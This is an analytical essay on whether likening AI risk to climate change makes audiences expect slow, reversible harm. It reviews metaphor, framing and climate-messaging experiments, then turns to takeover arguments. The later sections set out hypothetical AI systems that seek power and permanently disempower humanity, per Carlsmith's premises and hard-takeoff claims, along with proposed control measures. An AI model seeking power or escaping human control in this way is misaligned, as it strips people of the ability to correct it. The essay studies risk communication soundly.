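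The 35% from the Lowy question could understate or overstate how many people expect climate change to be gradual. It leaves out people who expect gradual effects but want expensive action now, because they would have to choose the serious and pressing view. It may also include people who chose the gradual view because they dislike spending money, whatever they think about the pace of climate change.

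The Australian figure and the 24% of Americans who chose the gradual picture in 2010 suggest that between a quarter and a third of a general audience holds the slow picture firmly enough to prefer it to the alternatives. Based on evidence from YouGov, Pew and Bellamy, about as many seem confident that the world will cope. The number who believe both can be no larger than the smaller of these two groups, and may be considerably lower. So claim 2 is wrong as a description of audiences in general. It is easier to defend the weaker claim that many other people have no fixed idea of the pace and assume change is gradual unless something prompts them to think otherwise. The best evidence for this is the 67% who thought that the climate had always shifted gradually.

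The proportion also varies widely with politics. The Chicago Council asked Americans the Lowy question in 2024, and 52% of Republicans chose the gradual, low-cost view, up from a plurality of 45% in the council's *Most Americans Say Climate Change Critical Threat* (2022). Among Democrats, 73% said the problem was serious and pressing. The LessWrong contributor who proposed explaining AI risk through climate change wanted to persuade the left, the group least likely to think climate change can wait. However, people can consider a problem pressing and still expect it to unfold over a century.

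## Whether the comparison makes people expect slow harm from AI

Perhaps a quarter to a third of a general audience pictures climate change as gradual. The comparison can mislead these people only if it makes them expect AI to cause harm at the same pace. Psychologists have a theory of how people make such inferences and have run many experiments on whether metaphors change what people think. Almost none of this research concerns AI, so it can suggest an answer but not settle the question.

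### How people reason from one case to another

In 1983 the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed an account of analogy called structure-mapping. On this account, people match the relations between things in a familiar case with those in a new case, then assume that whatever is connected to those relations in the familiar case also holds in the new one. In one of her examples, a student compares an atom to the solar system, pairing the nucleus with the sun and the electrons with the planets. The planets revolve around the sun because it is far heavier than they are and attracts them, so the student concludes that electrons revolve around the nucleus. The student doesn't conclude that the nucleus is yellow, because the sun's colour has nothing to do with why planets orbit it.

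Someone who hears that AI is like climate change might pair AI companies with oil companies, and AI researchers with climate scientists. They might then see AI companies as profiting from something that endangers everyone, and AI researchers as warning about the danger before other people can see it. They then fill the gaps in their knowledge of AI with whatever is connected to those two relationships in the climate case.

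Whether listeners expect harm from AI to be as slow as climate change depends on which similarity the speaker emphasizes. If the point is that scientists are warning early, slow harm is a reasonable inference. Scientists could warn about climate change early partly because greenhouse gases build up over decades and the oceans warm slowly, so a listener who knows this could reasonably infer that AI researchers are also watching the early stages of something that will take decades. If the point is that countries have to cooperate, pace hardly matters, because each country is tempted to leave the effort to others whether the harm takes a century or, as in a pandemic, a few months. Hassabis's version even gives listeners a reason not to expect slow harm, since he used climate change as an example of a response that came too late.

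Gentner's theory may weaken the objection, because it predicts that people will not carry over isolated facts, like the colour of the sun. Slowness may be such a fact for the many people who think of climate change as slow without knowing why. The bathtub studies showed that even graduate students misunderstand how carbon dioxide accumulates. People who do understand the accumulation have a reason to carry the pace over to AI, but they are also the most likely to notice that AI has nothing like the ocean to slow it down. In practice, though, a crude causal story, such as "the more we pollute, the worse it gets", may be enough for people to carry the pace over.

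People could also infer the pace from the speaker's choice of comparison, without any causal story. In *The Psychology of Framing*, a review of research on how wording affects thought, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) argue that framing effects are often a sensible response to messages that communicate different information. A listener might reason that someone who expected AI to cause a catastrophe within a week would have compared it to nuclear war, and take the choice of climate change as a clue that the speaker expects slower harm. The review stresses, however, that framing effects are not inevitable.

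Most listeners also have some picture of AI already. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked roughly 12,000 Americans to complete the phrase "AI is like" and sorted the answers into 20 groups, including tools, thieves, brains and gods. These metaphors, and how warm, competent and human-like they made AI seem, accounted for about a fifth of the variation in how much people trusted AI. Because the question was about how AI works, the answers are weak evidence of how fast people expect harm to come. But someone who already thinks of AI as a god or a thief has less need of the climate comparison to picture it.

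### Crime as a beast or a virus

The best-known experiments on metaphor and judgement are about crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in a fictional city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting the city. The crime statistics were identical. When asked what Addison should do, 74% of the beast group proposed enforcement, such as more police or jails, compared with 56% of the virus group. The others proposed social reforms, such as better schools.

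Before the experiment, the researchers asked 28 other people how they would deal with a real beast or a real virus in a city. Everyone wanted to capture the beast and then kill or cage it, and everyone wanted to find the source of the virus and stop it spreading. The students' answers about crime tended toward the same two approaches, as structure-mapping would predict. Only 15 of the 485 said the metaphor had influenced them, while most pointed to the statistics.

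Thinking about beasts or viruses did not produce the effect by itself. In a later experiment, people gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a crime report that didn't use the metaphor, and the two groups answered alike. The metaphor's position also seemed to matter. It influenced which aspects of the problem people wanted to investigate when it opened the report, but not when it came in the last sentence. If the climate comparison works the same way, a speaker who begins with it will influence listeners more than one who ends with it.

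Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, could not reproduce the main result in four experiments with a similar report. They added a group whose report called crime only a "problem", and in two of the experiments they asked for people's views before and after reading. The metaphor made no difference in any of the four, though reading about crime shifted people towards enforcement whichever word the report used.

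Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that the disagreement arose from one of the five policies on offer, neighbourhood watch programmes. People had rated these as closer to enforcement in 2011 but closer to social reform by 2014. When the programmes were classed as enforcement, the combined data from both teams appeared to show that the virus metaphor increased support for enforcement. When they were classed as social reform, the beast metaphor did so, by 34.0% to 29.6%.

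An effect that reverses when researchers reclassify a single answer deserves little trust. Thibodeau and Boroditsky's new experiment, which left out the disputed option, is better evidence. In it, 521 people chose between street patrols and school reform. The beast group chose patrols more often, but the gap was less than half the size of the original one.

| Experiment | How people met the metaphor | Enforcement, beast group | Enforcement, virus group |
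|---|---|---|---|
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011, 485 students | Several phrases | 74% | 56% |
| Same paper, 253 people | One word, first sentence | 71% | 54% |
| Same paper, 235 people | Synonym task only | 64% | 65% |
| Same paper, 178 people choosing what to investigate | One word, first sentence | 40% | 22% |
| Same paper, 172 people choosing what to investigate | One word, last sentence | 31% | 36% |
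| Steen and colleagues, 2014, 697 people in the two metaphor groups of their largest experiment | One word, first sentence | 53% | 55% |
| Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015, 521 people with two options | One word, first sentence | 61% | 53% |

In 2011, Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported that the metaphors made a larger difference than political party. In the 2015 experiment with two options, Republicans and Democrats differed by 22 percentage points, while the metaphor groups differed by fewer than eight.

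### The average effect of a metaphor

*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined 91 experiments with 34,783 participants. The overall effect of metaphors was 0.11, measured with Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by how widely individual answers vary. If answers follow a bell curve, about 54% of the people who read a metaphor would score above the midpoint of those who read a literal message, compared with 50% if the metaphor had no effect.

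The effect on beliefs was larger, at 0.29, which would put about 61% above the midpoint. An expectation about how fast AI will cause harm is a belief, so this is probably the best available guide to the size of the effect in claim 3, but only a rough one. Only 23 of the experiments measured beliefs, and these included beliefs about who was to blame and how threatening something seemed. There was also some sign that experiments with larger effects were more likely to be published in a journal, which would make the averages too high.

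Brugman and colleagues found a larger difference between kinds of metaphor. Metaphorical words had an average effect of 0.04, while messages built around a metaphorical idea, such as an election report focused on who is winning, had an average effect of 0.22. A passing remark that AI is like climate change may therefore have very little effect, while a campaign that borrows the climate movement's panels, targets and slogans could have more, even if it rarely mentioned the climate.

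This is enough to accept a modest form of claim 1. Listeners sometimes infer more from a comparison than the speaker states, but the average effect is small, and many comparisons have no measurable effect.

### Metaphors about the climate itself

Researchers have also tested metaphors for climate change. In these studies, climate change is the unfamiliar case that the metaphor is meant to explain, whereas in the AI comparison it is the familiar one. The studies are still useful because several examine questions close to that of pace.

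Flusberg, Matlock and Thibodeau (2017), in *Metaphors for the War (or Race) Against Climate Change*, had people read an article that described American efforts to cut emissions as a war, as a race or, in plain terms, as an issue. According to The Conversation's *Communicating climate change*, 3,000 Americans took part. Those who read about a war saw more urgency and risk than those who read about a race, and were more willing to change their own behaviour. People who read the plain version tended to fall in between.

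The race metaphor produced less urgency than the war metaphor, even though races are about speed. The researchers also varied whether the goals for cutting emissions concerned the near or the distant future, and the war metaphor's advantage was the same either way. Readers seem to have responded more to the death and destruction they associate with war than to anything about timing. If the same is true of AI, people who hear the climate comparison may take from it how bad the danger is and think little about how fast it will arrive. But feeling urgency is different from expecting harm to come quickly or slowly, and the race metaphor is about how fast people act, not how fast the damage happens.

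*Navigating the climate change minefield* (2024), an experiment with 1,542 Americans, compared texts describing climate change as a cliff edge, where danger comes suddenly at a single point, or as a minefield, where the risk grows with every step. Both metaphors made action seem more feasible without making it seem less urgent, but only when the text also mentioned what humans could do. The researchers were interested in despair, and measured urgency, feasibility and people's sense of their own influence. They did not ask whether readers of the cliff-edge text expected more sudden harm, which is the question that matters for AI.

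Words that imply speed do not always add urgency. The USC Schaeffer Center's *If you want Americans to pay attention to climate change* reports that, in a survey of 5,137 Americans, "climate crisis" and "climate emergency" created no more urgency than the familiar terms "climate change" and "global warming". Effects can also differ between audiences. In *The climate battle in America*, Gaele, Okonski and Martinez-Cruz (2025) found that war metaphors alarmed Republicans, while Democrats were more likely to act.

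A longer analogy that spells out its points seems to teach people more. The Conversation describes work by Kaitlin Raimi, Paul Stern and Alexander Maki, who compared climate change to a disease. Both tend to progress over time and are hard to reverse, and treating the cause usually works better than treating the symptoms. People who read this analogy were more likely to accept scientific explanations of global warming than people who read a different analogy or none. A speaker who explained AI risk at similar length, and included gradual progression among the similarities, would give listeners good reason to expect slow harm. But that speaker would be stating the gradual progression openly, while claim 1 is about features that nobody intended to convey.

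### Comparisons that steered policy

Officials and judges also reason by comparison, and their conclusions can last longer than a survey answer. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a review by Matthijs Maas, collects 55 analogies for AI, from stochastic parrots to nuclear weapons. The list includes AI as a pollutant of the environment and of society, but it does not include climate change.

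Maas describes several cases in which a comparison seems to have affected policy. The American military came to treat the internet as a "space", another domain of conflict like land or sea, which helped expand its role in cybersecurity and create US Cyber Command. In the mid-2000s, American courts handled cases about censorship by search engines by comparing the engines to newspaper editorials. Companies that make chatbots may escape liability for some false statements if judges treat chatbots as search engines, but may not if judges treat them as authors.

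One of Maas's cases closely resembles claim 3's point about pace. In debates over whether to publish AI systems that people could misuse, some researchers pointed to computer security, where disclosing a flaw has traditionally helped defenders because they can repair it. Maas notes that this may not apply to AI. A misused AI system may exploit weaknesses in society, such as people's willingness to believe a convincing fake, and these are much harder to repair than software. People who accepted the comparison risked also assuming that repairs would be possible, even if nobody had argued that they would be.

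These cases are histories, so they can't establish what would have happened without the comparison. The military might have built a cyber command whatever it called the internet. The cases also don't address how fast a harm would arrive. But Maas observes that proposals to copy an existing international organisation bring along assumptions about the problem it was built for, and these could include assumptions about pace. The IPCC's latest full assessment drew on five years of research. An AI panel that adopted the same schedule would work at the pace of climate science even if all its members expected AI to move faster. Chatonsky evidently saw this problem and wanted such a panel to report more often, perhaps every six months.

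### Two writers who reason from climate to AI

Two essays draw conclusions about AI from climate change. Gila, the software engineer who calls AI risk "real, but not existential", expects autonomous AI systems within a few years and does not expect them to share human goals, but he thinks people can manage them. He says developers should keep models away from the internet during testing and withhold any that prove dangerous, and humans should approve important decisions until there is overwhelming evidence of safety. If an AI system gains control of an organisation and starts breaking the law, he says the military should destroy it. He advises anyone who puts the chance of AI killing everyone by 2035 below 5% to stop worrying until 2030.

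Nearly all of this assumes that people will notice trouble in time and still be able to stop it. The objection is that comparing AI to climate change encourages this expectation, but Gila does not say that he got it from the comparison. He compares how bad the harm will be, never mentions its pace, and does not bring up climate again after the opening. He may well have first decided that AI was manageable and then looked for a familiar problem that he saw the same way.

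The inference is easier to see in *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change*. The essayist points out that progress on the climate took decades of patient work, from the first World Climate Conference in 1979 to the Paris Agreement in 2015, and concludes that AI safety will too. The essayist thinks people still have time to prepare, because AI's disruptions over the next few years will resemble problems society more or less knows how to handle, and the really serious risks will come later. The essayist therefore sees the task for now as creating the conditions for managing those risks rather than solving them.

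Yet the same essayist expects AI to move faster than climate change, allows for a sudden takeover, and says in a footnote that partial success is worth nothing against the most extreme risks. The essayist uses climate change as a guide to the pace of action on AI, but not to the pace of harm. Claim 3 doesn't account for this possibility. A person can know that the danger might be sudden and still plan for a campaign lasting decades, because a campaign that long eventually brought climate change under some control.

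The essay could be right about the need for a long-term strategy, since building organisations and political relationships takes years whether or not the danger is sudden. It also argues that either AI safety work will have to go faster or governments will have to slow AI down.

These two people chose to write about the comparison, so they are poor evidence about people who merely hear it. They show that an educated person can make the comparison and expect there to be time to respond, but not how often this happens or whether the comparison causes the expectation. Kohler and Chatonsky also made the comparison, and they said explicitly that AI could move faster.

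### An experiment that would test the claim

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that shows people a comparison of AI to climate change and then measures how fast they expect the harm to arrive. Claim 3 is therefore a guess, though a reasonable one, because a general theory and small effects in other fields support it.

Testing it would not be difficult. Researchers could give four groups the same short article about humans losing control of AI, with a different opening sentence for each group. In it, an expert would compare the danger to climate change, to nuclear war or to a pandemic, or would simply call it serious. All four groups would then answer the same questions:

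| What it measures | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | If people lost control of AI, how long would it take from the first serious signs until they could no longer stop it? | Days, months, years or decades |
| Warning | How likely is it that people would notice in time to prevent it? | 0 to 100% |
| Reversibility | If it happened, how likely is it that people could regain control within ten years? | 0 to 100% |

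The questions have to specify loss of control. If researchers asked only about "harm from AI", the climate group might think of unemployment and the nuclear group of killer robots. The groups would give different answers because they had different harms in mind, even if the comparison had not changed how quickly they expected any particular harm to happen. Researchers could check for this by first asking people to describe in their own words what they imagine.

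They should also ask how bad the outcome would be. Thibodeau and Boroditsky point out that replacing a metaphor with a supposedly neutral word can change how severe and vivid a message seems. Nuclear war may simply frighten people more than climate change does, and frightened people may give more alarming answers to every question.

At the end, participants would answer the same three questions about climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. If claim 3 is right, the climate comparison should lengthen the expected time mainly among people who think of climate change as slow. People who expect climate catastrophe to be abrupt might instead expect faster harm from AI. An average over the whole group would hide both effects.

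The experiment would need a large sample. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d* between two groups, at the usual 5% level of significance, each group needs roughly

*n* = 15.7 / *d*²

people. With an effect of 0.29, the average for beliefs, this comes to about 190 people per group. But suppose that only 30% of the audience pictures climate change as slow and that the comparison affects nobody else. The average effect then falls to about 0.09, and each group needs around 2,100 people, or some 8,300 in total. At a dollar per person, which is what Steen and colleagues paid in their American experiments, that would cost less than $10,000 before fees.

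The group that reads no comparison may be the most informative. If its answers matched those of the climate group, while the nuclear group expected much faster harm, people would already be assuming they had time to respond to harm from AI, and dropping the climate comparison would not correct them.

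## Whether expecting slow harm weakens concern

According to claim 5, people who expect slow harm from AI because of the climate comparison will worry less or favour the wrong measures. Nobody seems to have tested this on AI directly, but climate researchers have tested something similar. For nearly twenty years, some of them have warned the public about abrupt change, partly because they thought that describing climate change as gradual made people complacent. A few experiments have measured whether such warnings work.

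### Why slow threats might worry people less

In a 2008 paper on the parts of the climate system that could tip, Tim Lenton and his co-authors warned that smooth projections might lull society "into a false sense of security". Nadeau, Milkoreit and colleagues (2024) quote this warning in *Missing the (tipping) point*.

Psychologists have offered several reasons why expecting slow harm might weaken concern. If Weber is right that people take precautions mainly against what has frightened them, a slow process will rarely prompt them to act. People also get used to gradual change, because each summer seems normal next to the one before. A hazard that kills many people at once tends to cause more fear than one that kills the same number one at a time, which is why plane crashes make the news and most car crashes do not.

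*Informing the Boiling Frog* describes a test of how people get used to change. The researchers showed people climate records for a town, either as temperatures or as a chart of whether the local lake froze each winter, with equally strong trends in both. Compared with people who saw the temperatures, those who saw the lake chart thought that climate change had affected the town more, and even that the temperature had changed more. The full paper, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), reports an effect of *d* = 0.40, which is large for a change in presentation.

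One possible explanation is that a lake that used to freeze and now doesn't seems to have changed at a particular time, while a rising line has no such moment. *Informing the Boiling Frog* mentions another possible reason, which is that people may have felt more emotionally connected to the lake than to a temperature. The participants were also judging how much had already happened, so their responses are only indirect evidence about whether expecting future harm to be slow makes people worry less.

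### A straight line and a curve

Formanski and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of pace more directly. In the summer of 2020 they recruited 398 people for an online experiment in German and kept the 381 who passed the attention checks. They randomly assigned participants to four groups and asked everyone, among other things, how likely abrupt changes in the climate would be if emissions were not reduced.

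| Group | What participants saw | Average rating of how likely abrupt change is (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | A text about constant warming and a graph with a straight rising line | 4.81 |
| Nonlinear | A text about thresholds and abrupt change and a graph that curved upwards | 5.57 |
| Unspecified | A text that did not describe the pace | 4.49 |
| No message | Nothing | 4.79 |

The graphs were animated, with the line appearing across the screen over six seconds. All three texts warned that the changes might exceed people's capacity to adapt, so the linear group read about a slow harm that could still overwhelm society.

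People who received the nonlinear message considered abrupt change more likely than any other group did, with a difference of *d* = 0.54 from the linear group. But they did not think climate change was a greater risk, feel worse about it, consider it more catastrophic or think people would have less control over it. For overall risk, the results were about 80 times more likely if the messages made no difference than if they did.

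The answers from the whole sample count against claim 5 just as much. Asked whether climate change harms people one at a time (1) or many at once (7), participants answered 2.75 on average, so they mostly saw it as a chronic danger, one that does its damage over a long time. Yet their feelings about it averaged 6.30 on a scale where 7 was the most negative.

The high scores may also have kept the warning about abrupt change from having an effect, because people who are already very worried have little room to become more worried. They don't explain why the linear message failed to reassure anyone, because concern had plenty of room to fall, as claim 5 predicts it would. However, the linear group considered abrupt change just as likely as people who had read nothing did. The message had not made them expect slower change, so the experiment could not show whether expecting slower change reduces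 concern.

Participants could also win a €50 voucher in a lottery and decide in advance how much of it to give to an environmental organisation. Those who saw either the linear or the nonlinear message pledged about €7 more, on average, than those who saw no message, with no detectable difference between the two messages. Any concrete forecast may encourage people to give, but the researchers had not set out to test this, and the overall difference between the groups was only just statistically significant.

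Formanski and colleagues recruited participants through social media, mailing lists and a website where people exchange survey responses. Women and people with degrees were strongly overrepresented. The experiment also took place in the first summer of the Covid pandemic, when people had heard an unusual amount about exponential growth. The researchers designed it to detect effects of about *d* = 0.35 or larger. Brugman and colleagues found that metaphors had an average effect on beliefs of 0.29, which the experiment could easily have missed.

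### A larger experiment in Norway

Nadeau and colleagues had more than twice as many participants. In late 2022 they surveyed 851 Norwegian adults, chosen to match quotas for age, gender and region. Participants answered questions about how concerned they were about climate change, read a text that took two or three minutes, and answered the questions again. About half read about tipping points and the rest about climate change in general.

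Concern rose slightly among those who read about tipping points and did not change among the others. The researchers call the effect very small (*d* = 0.14, confidence interval 0.00 to 0.27), and they report a difference of 0.08 standard deviations between the two groups. Most of the change came from people who had already agreed that they were concerned and now agreed completely, so the text seems to have strengthened existing worry more than it created new worry.

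Pace may not explain even this small effect. The tipping-point text described abrupt change, but also irreversible change and the possibility that one tipping point might set off others. Nadeau and colleagues suspect that permanence worries people more than speed does. Before reading anything, 153 participants tried to give an example of a tipping point, and 46 of them mentioned that the change could not be undone. Only eight mentioned acceleration or other nonlinear change. Milkoreit's earlier survey of climate negotiators also found the most concern about irreversibility.

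If that suspicion is right, the objection may be wrong to focus on the speed of the harm. A listener who expects AI to take control slowly but permanently might worry as much as one who expects a sudden takeover. The comparison would weaken concern more by suggesting that people could reverse the harm later, as the students in the bathtub study seemed to assume about carbon dioxide.

The two experiments allow a rough estimate of how much concern the comparison could cost. Suppose the Norwegian text changed people's expectations of pace as much as the German message did (0.54), and that this alone raised their concern by 0.14, the larger of the two Norwegian figures. Concern would then change by about a quarter as much as the expected pace:

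0.14 / 0.54 ≈ 0.26

If the climate comparison shifts the expected pace of AI harm by 0.29, it would lower concern among the listeners it affects by about 0.08. If those listeners make up 30% of the audience, average concern across the audience would fall by about 0.02. Researchers would need more than 30,000 people per group to detect that reliably. The estimate combines two results from different countries, neither about AI, and the Norwegian researchers did not measure how fast people expected change. Even if the true effect were several times larger, the loss of concern would still be small.

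### The quarrel over tipping points

Climate researchers also disagree about whether warnings of sudden change help even when they alarm people. Kopp and colleagues argue that talk of tipping points conveys urgency without giving people a basis for action. Fear attracts attention, they write, but people are more likely to act in advance against threats that seem fairly certain and close to them, whereas tipping points are uncertain and their effects are spread across the world.

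Kopp and colleagues also doubt that tipping points lead governments to act. New policies often follow a crisis that everyone recognises, if someone has already worked out a remedy. New York City, for example, spent heavily on protection against climate change after Hurricane Sandy in 2012. Kopp told Grist, an environmental news site, that nobody will ever announce that today is the day the West Antarctic ice sheet is collapsing. Floods and heat waves give governments many more occasions to act, even though each is a small part of a slow process.

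They also worry about false alarms. If people mistake the 1.5°C target for a tipping point and nothing obvious happens when the world passes it, they may stop believing climate scientists. Others may decide it is too late to do anything.

Lenton replied in an email to Grist that tipping points are real and well established, and that readers of the critique might wrongly conclude they do not exist. In his experience, the term helps people understand the risks. He also regretted that climate researchers were arguing among themselves when they faced "a well-organized opposition". He still uses the term, which appears in the title of *Global Tipping Points Report 2025* (Lenton, Milkoreit and colleagues, 2025). Milkoreit, who led one of the report's sections, had also worked on the Norwegian experiment.

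The two sides are partly answering different questions. Lenton defends the term as a description of the climate and a way to explain it. The German experiment gives him some support, since a short text and a graph made people consider abrupt change more likely. Kopp and colleagues ask whether people then act on it. They present many of their claims as hypotheses and acknowledge that few studies have tested them. They fear that the term makes people feel helpless, but in the German experiment, people who read about abrupt change were just as confident that action could work.

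Kopp's point about crises is a problem for claim 5, which assumes that people expecting sudden harm are better prepared than people expecting slow harm. A sudden takeover without warning would provide no earlier crisis to prompt new laws, and every quiet year might make the people who predicted it look less credible. Slow harm from AI would produce failures and scandals along the way, and each would give politicians a reason to act, though what they did might not reduce the risk of takeover.

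### Which messages about AI move people

Campaigners who want the public to demand AI regulation have tested messages to find out which would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey in which 1,063 Americans compared 18 short messages on six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time.

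Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction came next, with modest scores. People more often rejected messages about inequality and mental health. Existential risk came last overall, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth.

People preferred the slow loss of jobs to the end of humanity as a reason to act, which at first seems to contradict claim 5. Trippenbach and colleagues say the extinction messages failed because people avoid reminders of their own death, find it hard to relate to a danger nobody has experienced, and underestimate exponential growth, so a rapid takeover feels unrealistic to them. Only the last reason concerns pace, and even there the problem is that people don't believe a takeover could happen that fast. If they did, they might be more frightened.

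The ranking as a whole doesn't match how quickly each harm would happen either. Messages about an attack with weapons of mass destruction, which would be very sudden, did better than messages about inequality, which usually grows over years. The themes differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of pace. For example, losing a job is more familiar than extinction, more personal and easier to believe. The method also measures only how compelling the messages are relative to one another, so a message in last place might still persuade people who saw it alone.

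For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total, most of them American and some British. One group read five news headlines, with short introductions, about existential risks from AI. A second group read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about benefits. A control group read none.

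The headlines about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in two of the experiments. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people still considered more likely than catastrophe. People also thought the two kinds of harm would have about equal impact if they occurred, even though catastrophe included human extinction.

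Concern about one kind of harm does not seem to reduce concern about the other, which is good news for anyone who wants to warn about both. But Hoes and Gilardi tested whether talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms. Claim 5 is closer to the reverse, that people who have slow and familiar harms in mind will worry less about catastrophe.

Longer warnings can change opinions more. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms affects readers' views, and found little or no effect. To check that their method could detect a change, they gave a separate group excerpts from three articles about catastrophic AI risks. One said AI "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". The 97 people in this group ended up with a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less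 confidence that safety testing can prevent harm.

The evidence on whether these readers became more worried about losing control of AI was inconclusive. The questions on that subject differed before and after the reading, which may have made a change harder to detect. The researchers also compared this group's answers only with its own earlier ones, so taking the survey twice could have caused some of the change. Still, several pages of warnings changed people's views, while in the main experiment a change of wording that left the content alone did very little. A single sentence comparing AI to climate change is probably more like the change of wording.

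Hearing the argument about extinction at length can also persuade people. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk by Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. After about an hour of talk, discussion and questions, the median estimate of the risk rose from around 50% to around 70% among the 89 people who answered both surveys. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before the event, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them.

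The audience had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group. Some people may also have felt they ought to give a higher number after listening to the speaker. The result is compatible with the poor ranking of the extinction messages, because a speaker with an hour can answer doubts that a single sentence leaves unanswered. But it provides little evidence about pace, because Kestin and Soares asked for the combined probability of extinction and of "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and someone could expect either to happen slowly.

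All these tests of AI messages change the kind of harm along with its pace. A test of pace alone would compare two descriptions of the same outcome, in which people permanently lose the ability to correct AI systems in 2035, with the same consequences. In one description they hand over control step by step during the preceding ten years, and in the other they lose it in a week. Both descriptions would also have to give people the same chance of preventing the outcome, because readers might otherwise assume that ten years of visible steps meant ten years of opportunities to stop. If readers of the gradual description were then less worried, pace would be the likely reason.

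### Equal concern and different remedies

Claim 5 can be true even if the expected pace of harm has no effect on concern. Two voters might both rate the danger at nine out of ten, even though one expects slow harm and wants retraining while the other expects a sudden loss of control and wants limits on what companies may build. A survey that asked only how worried they were would show no difference between them.

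The best remedy often depends on how fast the harm comes. Kopp and colleagues point out that several metres of sea-level rise would be far less dramatic over many centuries than over one or two, because people would have time to adapt. They also suggest that if scientists knew several parts of the climate system would tip at exactly 1.50°C of warming, it might be worth a great effort to stop at 1.49°C, perhaps even by spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. They think the real thresholds are far too uncertain to justify this. But someone who believed in an exact threshold could support the emergency measure without being any more worried about climate change than someone who preferred to cut emissions steadily.

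The experiments that described crime as a beast or a virus were also about remedies. The effect they found was small and is disputed, but it is at least a precedent for a comparison changing what people want done.

The focus groups behind the AI message test come closer to what the objectors fear. Participants were very concerned about losing their jobs to AI, but they rarely connected this with politics and often saw it as their own responsibility to retrain or protect their position. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that campaigns about jobs and children will create demand for structural measures that also reduce the larger risks. That may happen, but people worried about their children could be satisfied with age limits on chatbots, and people worried about their jobs with better unemployment benefits, neither of which would help much if an AI system escaped human control.

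The focus groups may have thought of retraining for reasons other than the pace of harm. People generally treat finding work as a private matter, whether a job disappears in an afternoon or over ten years. The doomsday readers also became less confident in one remedy, safety testing, but they had read about several catastrophic risks at once, so that change can't be attributed to pace either.

Researchers could settle this with an experiment using the two descriptions of 2035 if they asked about policy as well as concern. Participants might divide a fixed budget between helping people adjust to AI and preventing the loss of control over it, and say whether they would act now or wait for clearer signs of harm. A fixed budget would make them choose, whereas in an ordinary survey a worried person can support every measure. If readers of the slow description spent more on adjustment and were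 more willing to wait, the second half of claim 5 would hold even if both groups were equally concerned.

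## The case that the comparison understates sudden takeover

People who expect AI to cause harm slowly, and would rather spend money on adapting to that harm, are making a mistake only if their expectation is wrong. According to claim 4, it is wrong about the worst case, because the gravest risk from AI is sudden.

In *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2021) writes that denial of climate change dangerously delayed government action, and that denial of AI risk could also do great damage. He adds that AI may leave less room for error. He compares climate change to a soft (or slow) takeoff. The equivalent of a hard takeoff, in which AI goes from human-level to superhuman ability very quickly, would be "global temperature rising by 100 degrees in a week". That is about 170,000 times as fast as warming of three degrees in a century.

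This image conveys what a hard takeoff would be like, but it gives no reason to expect one. People who fear a takeover base that expectation on a longer argument.

### The takeover argument

Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, breaks the argument into six premises about the years up to 2070. Each assumes that the earlier ones are true:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy and persuasion. These systems also make plans and understand what they could do with power over people.
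2. People have strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the systems in use do seek power, and together cause more than a trillion dollars of damage.
5. This continues until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe.

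Carlsmith first put the chance that all six premises are true at about 5%, then raised it to more than 10% in May 2022. He calls his estimate highly unstable. Small changes in the probability of each premise change the result a lot. If each premise has a 60% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance of all six is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. Raising each to 70% gives about 12%.

None of Carlsmith's six premises is about speed. He says he relies less than some other writers on extremely rapid growth in capability, and he doesn't consider a discontinuous takeoff essential to the argument. Many AI systems could satisfy the fifth premise by gaining power gradually over years. An argument for sudden takeover needs further reasons to think that capabilities would grow quickly and that the systems would wait before acting.

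Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that AI progress has no reason to stop at the human level. The group, which includes Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the example of the board game Go. Within a year, AI went from never having won a match against even the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the best. They expect AI with human-level general ability to lead just as quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people in everything, including science and war.

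Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* offers a physical reason for the same expectation. Neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip can run about two billion cycles in that time, roughly ten million times as many. A computer can also fill a warehouse, and people can copy software far more easily than they can train a new expert. These figures suggest that the human brain is nowhere near the physical limit, though they do not mean that an AI system would think ten million times faster than a person.

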